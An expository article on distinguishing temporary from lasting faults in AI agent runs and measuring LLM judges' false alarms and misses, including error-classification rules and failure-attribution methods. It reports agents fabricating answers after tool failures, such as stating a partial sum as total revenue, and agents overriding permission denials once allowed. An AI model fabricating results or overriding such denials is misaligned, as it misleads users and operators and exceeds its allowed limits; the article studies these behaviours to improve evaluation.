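# Telling temporary from true failures in AI agent runs, and the balance between false alarms and missed errors in LLM judges

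## Agent errors, failed runs and the two mistakes a judge can make

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a web browser, a database or a payment system. Agents often make mistakes, many of them harmless. For example, a page may fail to load but appear on the second attempt, or the agent may notice that it typed into the wrong box and start again. Other mistakes cause the task to fail. Organisations that run thousands of agents cannot have people read every record, so many use a second language model as a judge. The judge also makes mistakes, either by passing bad work or by flagging good work.

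### What a run records

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a support desk that handles refund requests for an online shop. The agent has seven tools and a written procedure to follow: verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy for the item, confirm that the customer is eligible, refund exactly the authorised amount (or escalate the case if the customer is not eligible), and then reply.

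The agent works through this in a loop. It first writes some reasoning, such as a note that it needs the order number before it can find the right policy. It then acts by calling a tool and receives an observation, which is whatever the tool returns. The observation is added to the text the model reads before its next step. A run, or trajectory, is the full record of the reasoning, actions, observations and final message in one attempt. For agents that operate a browser or phone, the observations are mostly screenshots or page content.

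An error is a wrong step or a wrong state within a run. A failure is a run that ends without doing what the user asked. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) draw nearly the same distinction in *When to Intervene?*, where an error is an incorrect state that *may* lead to failure. For example, if the refund agent skips the eligibility check and the customer happens to be eligible, the customer still gets the right amount and a reply identical to the one in a correct run. Mohammadi calls this kind of error silent, and calls an error loud when the refund or escalation itself comes out wrong.

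A run can also fail without any error by the agent. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that finds the right product but meets a login wall before it can add the item to the cart. The paper scores the process and the outcome separately because an agent can do everything right without completing the task. When a failed run does contain errors, the most important is usually the critical failure, the earliest error from which the agent never recovers.

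### Three things called "transient"

Writers on agents use "transient" for at least three different things, and it helps to give each its own name.

A temporary fault lies in a tool or website and can clear when the agent repeats the same call. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, deliberately broke agents' tools in nine ways. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases cleared on a retry half the time. The other six, including denied permissions, missing files and corrupted output, were lasting faults that came back on every retry. The error message often shows which kind of fault occurred. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) treats wording such as "timed out", "connection reset" and "Bad Gateway" as the sign of a temporary fault.

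A recovered error is a mistake the agent makes and whose effect it removes later in the same run. In one run that Duan and colleagues examined, an agent searching for flights selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It recognised the problem one step later and reopened the airline's site three steps after that. An agent can also recover without visibly recognising its mistake. For example, it may switch back and forth between two product pages although it already knows that only one product fits the budget, and then choose that product. Agents recovered from 725 of the 1,403 errors in Duan and colleagues' dataset, and 172 of those recoveries had no identifiable point at which the agent noticed the error.

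A passing oddity looks like an error but isn't one. In *GUITester*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a system that looks for defects in phone apps and gives the screen three seconds to respond to each action. When an article in the Zillow property app took longer than that on two attempts, the system reported a broken link, although the page was only slow. Checking whether the screen is ready, instead of waiting a fixed time, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *WaitLens* (2026) uses a vision model for this check and still returned the screenshot too early in 15.64% of interactions, partly because content that hasn't loaded can look like an area left empty on purpose.

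This difference affects how to score a judge. A judge that flags a slow page has raised a false alarm by any definition. When it flags an error the agent recovered from, something did go wrong, and whether the flag counts as a false alarm depends on what the person running the agent wanted to know.

### What an LLM judge reads, and what its verdict is for

An LLM judge is a language model that reads some or all of a run and gives a verdict on it. The simplest kind uses a single prompt. The prompt in *AJ-Bench* (2026) contains the instruction and the run, along with directions to analyze the run neutrally, look for errors, and end the answer with TRUE or FALSE.

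Judges differ in what they receive. Some get only the user's request and the agent's final reply, so they cannot detect the skipped eligibility check, because their input is the same whether or not the agent skipped it. Others get every step. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges for phone agents that receive the last screenshot with the interface tree (the app's underlying list of buttons and fields), judges that receive all the screenshots, and one that works mainly from text. Rosset and colleagues describe two older judges for web agents. WebVoyager's judge receives the screenshots and the final answer but not the list of actions, while WebJudge receives the actions and selected screenshots but not the final answer, because the agent may have made the answer up. *AJ-Bench* was built to test judges that can inspect the system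 itself, for example by checking whether the refund is in the database.

The verdicts serve as benchmark scores, where the share of runs that the judge passes is the agent's success rate. They also serve as training signals. In reinforcement learning the verdict is the reward, so passing a bad run trains the agent to repeat it. Verdicts can also serve as live alarms. *Wink* (Nanda, Maddila and colleagues at Meta, 2026) describes a system that checks coding agents at fixed intervals while they work and inserts a correction when it finds misbehaviour. Because each flag triggers an intervention, the team required at least 80% of flags to be right.

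### The four outcomes and the measures built on them

With "positive" meaning that an error is present, a verdict can meet the truth in four ways.

| | Judge flags the run | Judge passes the run |
|---|---|---|
| Run is faulty | Correct flag (true positive, TP) | Missed error (false negative, FN) |
| Run is sound | False alarm (false positive, FP) | Correct pass (true negative, TN) |

The same table works for single steps. Five measures come up repeatedly:

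- Recall is the share of faulty runs that the judge flags, TP / (TP + FN).
- The false-alarm rate is the share of sound runs that the judge flags, FP / (FP + TN).
- Precision is the share of flags that are right, TP / (TP + FP).
- Cohen's kappa is agreement beyond chance, (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement between judge and human labels and *p*ₑ is the agreement that their overall rates of flagging would produce by luck. Zero is chance and 1 is perfect.
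- AUROC applies to judges that give a score, and is the probability that a random faulty run scores as more suspicious than a random sound one. A coin toss gets 0.5.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) use this convention in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, with misbehaviour as the positive class. Papers that grade success usually do the reverse. Wang and colleagues define a positive as a successful run, and so do Rosset and colleagues, who report a false positive rate of 0.01 and a false negative rate of 0.32 for their judge, the Universal Verifier, on 140 web runs. The judge therefore passes 1% of failed runs as successes, which gives a recall of 99% for failures. It also rejects 32% of successful runs, which is its false-alarm rate. A reader who assumed the error-detection convention would wrongly conclude that the judge misses 32% of failures and raises false alarms on only 1% of successes.

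Accuracy, kappa and AUROC are the same whether success or failure is the positive class, but precision changes and has no simple conversion. In a paper that treats success as positive, precision is the share of *passes* that are correct, which is little help in deciding how far to trust a flag.

### Why most flags can be wrong when the judge is fairly good

Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs are faulty, and a judge has 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate. The judge flags 40 of the faulty runs and misses 10. It also flags 95 of the 950 sound runs. Only 40 of its 135 flags are right, so its precision is about 30%, and someone who investigates every flag will find nothing wrong about 70% of the time.

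If 500 of the 1,000 runs were faulty, the same judge would raise 450 flags and 400 of them would be right, a precision of 89%. Kappa would also rise, from 0.39 in the first case to 0.70 in the second, so comparing kappas across datasets with different shares of faulty runs can mislead. Accuracy is an even worse guide, because the judge is right on 89.5% of runs in the first case, while a judge that passed every run would be right on 95%.

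Test sets usually contain a much higher share of faulty runs than real traffic does, so a judge's precision on a test set can overstate its precision in practice. In Mohammadi's set, 300 of 400 runs are faulty. A judge that read only the reply had 61% recall and a 33% false-alarm rate there, so its precision was about 85%. If 5% of runs were faulty, its precision would be 9%. When faults are rare, estimating precision also requires a very exact estimate of the false-alarm rate. A judge that read all the steps raised no false alarms on 100 sound runs, but 100 runs are too few to rule out a true rate of 3.6%. At that rate, its precision with 5% faulty runs would be 55% rather than 100%.

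### A stricter judge and a better judge

We can model a judge as giving each run a suspicion score and flagging every run above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human observers, separates the choice of threshold from the ability to tell runs with errors from runs without them. Sensitivity, which measures that ability, is *d′* = *z*(recall) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The criterion, which measures where the threshold sits, is *c* = −½ [*z*(recall) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]. A lower *c* means the judge flags runs more readily.

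The judge in the example has a *d′* of 2.12. The table below shows how moving its line changes the results on the same 1,000 runs. It assumes that suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for sound and faulty runs, which is a simplification. The last row is for a judge with a *d′* of 3.

| Judge | Recall | False-alarm rate | Flags | Right flags | Missed errors | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
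| As in the example | 80% | 10% | 135 | 40 | 10 | 0.93 |
| Same judge, stricter | 90% | 20% | 235 | 45 | 5 | 0.93 |
| Same judge, more lenient | 50% | 1.7% | 41 | 25 | 25 | 0.93 |
| Better judge | 80% | 1.5% | 55 | 40 | 10 | 0.98 |

Greater strictness buys five more errors here for 95 more false alarms. The better judge removes 80 false alarms and misses nothing extra.

A judge can reach high recall just by flagging almost every run. One small model that Mohammadi tested flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every sound one. Its recall was 99%, even though it could not tell faulty runs from sound ones.

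In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) show experimentally that a judge's threshold for reporting an error can move. Five language models reviewed restaurant recommendations that were either correct or broke one of the user's criteria, and the models could always see the evidence. The researchers changed only the account of how the assistant had reached its answer. As the account went from absent to detailed, false alarms rose from 39% to 60% and accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. The models had become more likely to report errors but no worse at telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones, as *d′* went from 2.42 to 2.66. Recall was at least 99% throughout, which makes *d′* hard to estimate precisely but does not affect the finding that false alarms rose.

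Whether a shift like this is bad depends on how much harm each mistake does. Chen and colleagues weight the miss rate by the harm of a miss and the false-alarm rate by the harm of a false alarm, then add the two. When half the items are flawed, the detailed account is worth using only if a missed error does about fifteen times as much harm as a false alarm. The ratio would have to be higher if flawed items were rarer, as they are in most real traffic.

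How the verdict is used also matters. Wang and colleagues trained a phone agent with each of two equally accurate judges. At the best checkpoint, the agent trained with the judge that let fewer failed runs through had a success rate 2.7 points higher on the easier tasks. The two agents tied on the full task set at the final checkpoint, so this is only weak evidence that missed errors do more harm than false alarms in training.

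Adjusting an LLM judge is less straightforward than moving a threshold. A judge that answers TRUE or FALSE has no visible threshold, but repeated verdicts can be used to create one. Mohammadi applied the same judge three times to each run. By majority vote, it caught 16% of the replies that contained an invented promise, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Flagging whenever any of the three verdicts was negative raised these figures to 36% and 2%, but cut overall precision at a 5% fault rate from 82% to 70%. Other settings may change ability and strictness together. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) varied the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, over 168,000 factual trials and found that it shifted both. Choosing a different model often involves a trade-off too. Across 22 models, Yang and colleagues found that those with fewer misses tended to have more false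 alarms.

### Where the positions divide

People who work on these problems disagree about which errors should count as failures. The data of Duan and colleagues contain 1,403 errors, but only 678 that the agent did not undo. Judgments can also depend on who is assessing the run. An auditor may consider a refund paid without the eligibility check a breach, even if the customer considers it a success.

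The other question is whether an LLM judge can reliably find the errors that matter. Some researchers expect better evidence and design to make the judge good enough. Others would leave as much as possible to fixed checks in code and small statistical detectors. A third group accepts that the judge will keep raising false alarms and missing errors. They propose measuring how often it does each on runs with known answers, then using those rates to correct the totals.

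## Faults that come from tools and websites rather than from the agent

Some errors in a run start in the tools, and a program can sort many of them without a judge. If a server returns a "temporarily unavailable" error, the agent should call it again. If the error is "access forbidden", another call will get the same result. Fixed rules for these errors take almost no compute and give the same verdict every time, and when a rule goes wrong, an engineer can see which one. This leaves the judge for errors that need interpretation.

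### Sorting faults by their error messages

*Same Error, Different Recovery* includes a full set of rules of this kind. They run in the software that serves the model and check each tool result before the model reads it. The software first determines whether a call failed by looking for an explicit flag, such as the "isError" field in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. If there is no flag, it applies rules written for four coding agents. For any other agent, it checks whether the result begins with a standard error text, such as "Traceback" or "HTTP 5". It ignores error words further into the text, since a tool that runs a test script and returns the script's "TypeError" has worked properly.

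The program then searches the start of the message for words from three lists, in a fixed order, and assigns the class of the first list that matches.

| Order | Class | Sample words | Correct next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unrecoverable | "permission denied", "read-only", "Forbidden", "Unauthorized" | Stop and tell the user |
| 2 | Temporary | "rate limit", "Service Unavailable", "connection reset", "timed out" | Repeat the same call |
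| 3 | Fixable | "must not be empty", "Invalid parameters", "unexpected keyword argument" | Correct the call and send it again |
| 4 | Ambiguous | Anything else, such as a missing file | Depends on the context |

The order matters when a message contains words from two lists. A message with both "Forbidden" and "timed out" counts as unrecoverable, so the agent stops instead of retrying. Fixable errors are mostly the agent's own mistakes, caught by the tool, so the rules also help separate a bad call from a broken tool.

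The rules deliberately leave out some common messages because they are ambiguous. A web request may time out just because the server is busy, while a command in the agent's own shell may need longer than the limit allows and would time out again. HTTP 404 ("not found") covers both temporary and permanent conditions.

This caution limits how many errors the rules can cover. The researchers finalized the rules before looking at ToolMaze, a benchmark that breaks tools on purpose, and then applied them to its 1,176 error messages. The rules produced the right advice for 29.8% of the messages, the wrong advice for 3.9% and no advice for 66.3%. When they produced advice, it was right about 88% of the time, and every mistake was a lasting fault treated as temporary.

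Even with this partial coverage, passing the program's advice to the model in a short note raised the pass rate on tasks with broken tools by 14.2 points for smaller models and 10.5 points for larger ones. On a lasting fault, a "pass" means only that the model stopped calling tools. A version that was given the exact kind of every fault scored another 17 to 19 points higher. Tools that label their own errors may therefore help more than longer word lists, although the two versions also differed in where they placed the advice.

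### What agents did when their tools failed

Kaynar and colleagues tested four agents on 30 tasks with broken tools, for a total of 2,100 runs. Each task had a second way to reach the answer. They graded each final answer as correct, as a fabrication (a wrong or unsupported value stated as fact), or as an honest failure (the agent reported a problem or gave no result).

| Fault | What a retry brings | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
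|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Works half the time | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | Works half the time | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Database locked | Works half the time | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |
| Not found | Fails again | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Script exits with an error | Fails again | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Login required | Fails again | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission denied | Fails again | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
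| Corrupted output | Same corruption | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Incomplete output | Incomplete again | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |

Agents reached the right answer about as often with temporary faults as with several kinds of lasting fault. They did so in 55% to 60% of runs with a temporary fault, and in 56% to 59% of runs with a missing item, a failing script or corrupted output. An agent can succeed despite a lasting fault if there is another way to get the data. Because an agent can also fail by handling a temporary fault badly, an operator who learns that a fault was temporary still has to check how the run ended.

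Incomplete output did the most damage, and it came with no error message. One agent received half of the rows and reported their sum, $32,000, as the revenue. The true total was $48,750. To check that the returned content was responsible, the researchers broke the same call in different ways. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs when the call returned part of the data, and in 16.0% when it returned a refusal. Rules that check for error messages cannot catch incomplete output, and a retry brought back the same incomplete data.

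### How much a failed retry reveals

When the error message doesn't show whether a fault is temporary, the agent can retry. Suppose that half of all faults are temporary and that each retry has a 50% chance of clearing a temporary fault. Out of 1,000 faults, all 500 lasting ones would remain after three retries, along with an average of 62.5 (one in eight) of the 500 temporary ones. A fault that remains after three retries therefore has a 500 / 562.5, or 89%, chance of being lasting.

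In general, if *L* is the share of faults that are lasting and *q* is the chance that a retry fails when the fault is temporary, the probability after *n* failed retries is

*P*(lasting) = *L* / (*L* + (1 − *L*) *qⁿ*).

The answer depends heavily on *L*. The table keeps *q* at one half.

| Lasting faults at the start | After 1 failed retry | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 31% | 47% |
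| 50% | 67% | 80% | 89% |
| 91.3% | 95% | 98% | 99% |

The last row uses a figure from *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026), which draws on problem reports from 1,774 public projects that provide tools for agents. Of the 13,824 classified reports it used, 91.3% described permanent faults. That share is probably too high for everyday traffic, because few people report a timeout that went away. The researchers treat it as a stress test.

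The formula also assumes that each retry is independent of the others, which is often untrue. If a server is down for ten minutes, three retries within ten seconds will all fail. If half of the temporary faults are outages of this sort, the chance that three quick failures came from a lasting fault drops from 89% to 64%. Waiting longer between attempts makes each one more informative.

### Whether agents can tell the difference themselves

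Without help, agents often retry too little or too much. *Same Error, Different Recovery* tested six open models on temporary errors that arrived as ordinary tool results. Five of them repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. The sixth, Llama-3.1-8B, repeated it in 98%, but it was no better at recognising temporary faults. It stopped after only 2% of unrecoverable errors, while the other five always stopped.

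Stronger models retry more sensibly, though not consistently. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tools with meaningless names, so each agent had to work out what every tool did. In one condition, 15% of valid calls timed out at random. The table shows how often models repeated a call that had timed out, and how many of 20 episodes they completed by solving all five tasks.

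| Model | Retried at once | Retried eventually | Episodes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.8% | 78.7% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 58.6% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.9% | 59.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.9% | 47.8% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.1% | 32.8% | 50% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 17.3% | 43.3% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.9% | 18.7% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 0% |

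Toh and colleagues interpret a high retry rate as a sign that the model recognised the timeout as noise, but it is a rough sign at best. Gemini 3.5 Flash seldom retried and still completed 85% of episodes, perhaps because an agent that is only exploring can often do without a particular call. GPT-5.4 retried often but completed only 10% of episodes even when no calls timed out. Temporary failures became harder to tell from true ones when some tool names also changed between tasks and the agents had tight step limits. GPT-5.4's eventual retry rate fell to 43.6%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose to 88.8%.

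The software around the model also affects what happens after a fault. Iannillo and colleagues ran two open models, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, in three agent frameworks and recorded what followed 1,302 faulty calls.

| Framework | Called the same tool | Switched tools | Made no more calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Bench planner | 21% | 68% | 11% |
| LangChain | 24% | 33% | 44% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 18% | 33% | 49% |
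| All three | 21% | 57% | 22% |

The MCP-Bench planner draws up a new list of tools in every round, so the agent can easily switch tools. The other two frameworks end the run as soon as the model writes a plain reply, which makes it easy for the agent to give up and answer with whatever it has.

The researchers also examined reasoning from the 120B model and found no case where the model worked out whether a fault was temporary or permanent. It usually guessed that it had used the wrong parameters. In 38 runs, an agent called the same failing tool at least three times in a row, and in one run it did so 12 times. But only 9 of the 1,905 injected faults were not permanent, so the experiment cannot show whether these agents would have retried temporary faults more often.

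### Obstacles outside the agent's control

Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft distinguish uncontrollable factors, which are obstacles that persist whatever the agent does, from controllable factors, which are mistakes the agent could have avoided. Uncontrollable factors include CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep programs out), login walls when the user has supplied no password, sold-out items, closed businesses and searches with no matching result. Controllable factors include choosing the wrong product, claiming success without evidence, ignoring a filter the site provides and giving up after one failed attempt.

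The Universal Verifier's process score is the points the agent earned on a list of criteria, divided by the points available. Criteria that don't apply count toward neither total. In one task, the agent had to find the price of a window seat on a direct flight, and the price criterion would not count if no such flight existed. The outcome is a yes-or-no judgment of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

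| What happened | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A login wall or CAPTCHA blocked the agent, which reported it clearly | Success | Failure |
| The agent got round the obstacle by using another source | Success | Success |
| The agent chose the wrong date or product | Loses points | Failure if it affects the goal |
| The agent added an item that nobody asked for | Loses points | Failure |

A shop that wants to know how many customers got what they asked for needs the outcome score, while a developer deciding whether to change the agent needs the process score. The two can differ widely. On 597 tasks from the WebTailBench benchmark, an agent built on GPT-5 passed 63.5% on process and 39.9% on outcome. Obstacles don't account for the whole gap, because a mistake that spoils the result may take only a few points off the process score.

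Whether a factor counts as controllable depends partly on whether the fault is temporary. The judge should blame the agent for too little effort if it abandons the task after a page fails to load once, but not if the site is down all day. It also depends on what the agent is allowed to do. Kaynar and colleagues normally prevented agents from changing file permissions. When they lifted that restriction, DeepSeek-V4's success rate on permission faults rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 0% to 4.2%. Many operators would not want an agent to override a denial this way, so the list of uncontrollable factors has to reflect the operator's rules as well as what is technically possible.

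People also find process harder to judge than outcome. Two annotators who assessed the same web runs agreed on the outcome in 79.6% of cases and on the process in 72.8%.

### Infrastructure errors in benchmark scores

The machines that run a test can also fail, and the failure then counts against the agent's score. Anthropic had this problem with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out at a command line. Anthropic's system guaranteed each task a fixed amount of memory and shut the task down as soon as it used more. A brief spike could end a run that would otherwise have succeeded, and most of the resulting errors had nothing to do with the model's ability. The company's paper, *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, reports infrastructure error rates between 0.5% and 5.8%, depending on the setup. Scores differed by 6 percentage points between the setups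 with the least and the most resources, more than the gap between the top models on some leaderboards.

In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing these raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but hardly changed their ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.958 between the old and new orders. Such defects distort estimates of how often an agent fails much more than they distort comparisons between agents. The notes on the corrected version (Terminal-Bench, 2026) report the largest gains on tasks where failures came from changes in outside software, unsuitable resource limits or badly specified instructions. Several tasks that no agent had solved turned out to be solvable.

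For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench raised the time limit on every task to eight hours and recalibrated memory and processing power. Most of the remaining errors are refusals by the model and answers that exceed its length limit. The maintainers also decided that if they change the agent's environment in future, everyone must run the tests again, but if they change only the grading, the old runs just need to be regraded. For the same reason, a better judge can correct a bad verdict on a complete run, but it cannot determine what an agent would have done if a memory limit had not stopped it.

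### When retrying does harm

Automatic retries can hide a fault that needs repair. If a service fails on half of its calls, independently each time, an agent that retries up to three times still gets an answer about 94% of the time, and the service looks healthy to anyone who checks only whether runs succeed. This could happen in practice because the standard software for calling OpenAI's and Anthropic's models repeats requests by default after some server errors.

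Limiting retries and logging failures addresses most of this objection. Kaynar and colleagues instructed a supervising model to allow one or two retries after a temporary fault, then have the agent switch to another source or report the problem. The model was to allow no retries after a denial. The rules in *Same Error, Different Recovery* record every failure they detect, including those in runs that end well, so an operator can still see that a service is getting worse.

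Retrying too often also seems to harm the answer less than accepting bad data does. In Kaynar and colleagues' runs with lasting faults, agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated an answer in 7.0% of cases, compared with 20.7% for agents that retried once or not at all. Part of this difference arises because incomplete output gives an agent no visible reason to retry.

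Retrying can do harm when the first attempt may have worked. If a refund request times out, the error message can't show whether the payment went through, and a second request could pay the customer twice. *Same Error, Different Recovery* therefore recommends limiting automatic retries to calls that only read data, calls that have the same effect however often they are made, and calls to systems that recognise and discard duplicates. For anything else, the agent's software should check whether the first attempt worked before retrying. The paper's rules don't yet enforce this, and the researchers did not measure how often retries caused duplicate actions.

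## Whether an error that the agent later fixed should count

Anyone who wants to measure a judge first has to decide whether errors the agent later fixed should count, because the choice can greatly change the judge's false-alarm rate. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, examined 610 successful runs by coding agents and found that the agent had recovered from at least one error in 71% of them. A judge that flagged exactly those runs would have a false-alarm rate of 71% on this set if only unrecovered errors count, and 0% if every error counts.

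### The case for counting only unrecovered errors

Most errors in a failed run did not cause the failure. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had three annotators mark every error in 50 failed runs. They found 381, an average of 7.6 per run, and only one in each run was critical. Of the other 331, the agent repaired 62%. Another 7% did no harm, as when an agent counted four search results as two and never used the count. The remaining 31% lasted until the end of the run. A developer who gave all 381 errors equal attention would spend most of the time on ones the agent had already repaired.

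Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, built an annotation procedure on this view at Microsoft. They collected 170 failed runs from customer service, cloud incident handling, software development, and web and file tasks, and annotated each one in two stages:

1. Mark every point at which the agent failed to make progress toward a correct outcome, including errors it later recovered from. Record the step, a short description and a reason.
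2. Find the critical failure, the earliest failure in the causal chain from which the agent does not recover. Assign it one of nine causes, such as misreading a tool's output or inventing information.

The first stage makes annotators consider early errors before ruling them out. In 44 runs of Magentic-One, a team of agents for web and file tasks, they marked 295 failures, of which 44 were critical. One run contained 22 failures.

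Three annotators independently labelled 30 of the runs. Cohen's kappa for the three pairs was 0.93, 0.87 and 0.90, and the paper reports a mean of 0.89. It uses these figures mainly as evidence that people apply the nine causes consistently, so they may not show how well people agree on the exact step. Qi and colleagues measured agreement on the step, using a version of kappa for more than two annotators. It was 0.91 on customer-service runs, which averaged 29 steps, but 0.67 on coding runs, which averaged 120.

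A run from Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of agents that Zhang and colleagues released in 2025, shows what the second stage adds. The benchmark's label puts the failure at step 3, where an agent called WebSurfer could not open the documents it needed. Barke and colleagues found that the agents recovered from this when the coordinating agent gave the job to FileSurfer, which was better suited to PDFs. The critical failure came at step 33, when FileSurfer tried to read the downloaded file from a location that did not exist. A developer who trusted the original label would have worked on web access, for which the agents already had a fallback.

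The original label still has some basis, because Who&When defines the decisive error as the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If WebSurfer had opened the documents at step 3, the team would not have needed FileSurfer, and the run might well have succeeded. The two definitions can lead to different labels when an agent recovers from an error by taking a new route and then makes a fatal mistake on that route.

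*Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) explicitly excludes errors that the agent corrects without affecting the outcome, such as a mistake in a command's syntax. It divides each task into subtasks and defines a failure as the first subtask that the agent gets wrong. To move a customer to the cheapest flight, for example, the agent must retrieve the customer's profile, find the reservation, find the cheapest alternative and change the booking. The researchers used 142 failed runs annotated this way to decide how to change the agents' tools, for example by moving ranking and rule checks out of the model and into code. Success rates rose by an average of 6.7% to 12.5% without any change to the models.

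### How AgentRx looks for the critical failure

Annotating the 170 runs took 62.5 hours, so Barke and colleagues also built a program, AgentRx, to do it. AgentRx converts the record of a run into a standard format and then writes constraints, which are rules that a correct run should satisfy. Some apply to the whole run, and it derives these from the tools' specifications and the written policy, if there is one. It writes others at each step, based on the task and what has happened so far.

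Each constraint has a guard and an assertion. The guard determines whether the constraint applies at a given step, for example by checking whether the agent has just called a particular tool. Only if the constraint applies does the program test the assertion and record whether the step satisfied or violated it, along with the evidence. Ordinary code tests assertions about structured data, such as whether a call contains the required fields, and a language model tests those that need interpretation.

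In one run, a shop's agent looked up a product and reported 11 available T-shirt options. AgentRx generated a constraint that counted the options in the tool's response and compared the total with the agent's. The numbers differed, so AgentRx logged the violation along with the part of the run that contradicted the agent's count.

A judge model then reads the task, the run, the log and a checklist of yes-or-no questions about the nine causes. It names the first step whose violations are enough to explain the failure. The judge can disregard a violation, as it must when the agent has already repaired the damage.

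The table shows how often a GPT-5 judge named exactly the right step, with and without the log.

| Runs | Median steps | Judge alone | Judge with log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Cloud incidents | 3 | 80.2% | 81.7% |
| Magentic-One | 33 | 32.6% | 34.1% |
| Runs from two earlier datasets | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The log helped considerably in two of the four groups and made little difference in the others. It can also mislead the judge. In one Magentic-One run, the coordinating agent wrongly assumed a PDF had downloaded and based its plan on that. The evidence given to the judge centred on a safety block much later, at step 51, and the judge blamed the block. A cheaper version of AgentRx, which writes all its constraints at once, costs $0.18 per run, compared with $0.05 for the judge alone.

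### How often programs find the right step

When Zhang and colleagues released Who&When, the best methods found the right step in about 15% of runs with 10 steps and in almost none of the runs with close to 100 steps. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures and attributes part of the difficulty to models that pick minor errors the agent can still correct.

Later methods explicitly handle errors that the agent fixed. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) labels how each suspicious step affects later ones. If a later step corrects an error and the error's effects go no further, *FALAT* drops it from the list of candidates. It then asks a model whether correcting each remaining candidate would have produced the right answer. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps how later steps used, amplified or corrected information from earlier ones, and gives that map to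 the judge.

The next table gives exact-step accuracy on Who&When. The totals in the first four rows are weighted averages of the two columns before them.

| Method | Automatically built teams (126 runs) | Hand-built teams (58 runs) | All 184 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, one prompt | 21.9% | 3.4% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, one prompt | 38.8% | 18.9% | 33% |
| FALAT with DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.0% | 29.1% | 35% |
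| FALAT with MiniMax 2.5 | 46.0% | 25.9% | 40% |
| DeFA with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | | | 48.9% |
| DeFA with GLM-5.2 | | | 52.7% |

The best programs now find the labelled step about half the time. Part of the improvement probably comes from newer models, since Rafi and colleagues and Deng and colleagues used different ones.

DeFA scores much higher, 76.3% to 80.3%, on 300 text runs from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, but a single prompt already scores 68% to 72% there. The benchmark's builders inserted the errors, which may make them easier to find than errors that arise naturally.

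Many wrong answers are close to the labeled step. On the original benchmark, DeFA comes within three steps of the label in about 70% of runs. A single prompt names the exact step in only 15% to 18% of runs, but comes within one step in about 46%. A near miss may be good enough for a person who will read that part of the run anyway, but a program that restarts the agent automatically needs the right step.

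### Whether the labelled step caused the failure

These scores all treat a label as the truth. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested such labels by experiment. They took failed coding runs, restored the computer to its state after a given step, and let the agent continue many times from there. The share of continuations that succeed estimates *V*(*hₜ*), the agent's chance of success after step *t* with the steps it has left. The loss at step *t* is

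Δ*ₜ* = *V*(*hₜ*₋₁) − *V*(*hₜ*).

If an agent succeeds in 60% of continuations from just before step 12 and 10% from just after it, then step 12 lowered its chance of success by 50 percentage points. Over a failed run, these drops add up to the agent's initial chance of success. Each step therefore has a share of the responsibility for the failure, and a step that partly repairs earlier damage has a negative share.

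The researchers did this for 47 failed runs, with an average of 331 continuations per run. They also asked four judge models to name the first mistake in each run. Only 7 of the 188 answers identified the step where the agent's chance of success fell the most. At 66% of the steps the judges named, the chance of success did not fall. It also did not fall at 5 of the 10 tested steps that a human annotator had named.

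The estimates are noisy because the researchers typically ran 16 continuations on each side of a labelled step. If the true chance of success fell from 55% to 45%, samples of that size would show no fall about a third of the time. The runs also came only from tasks that the agent sometimes solved and sometimes didn't.

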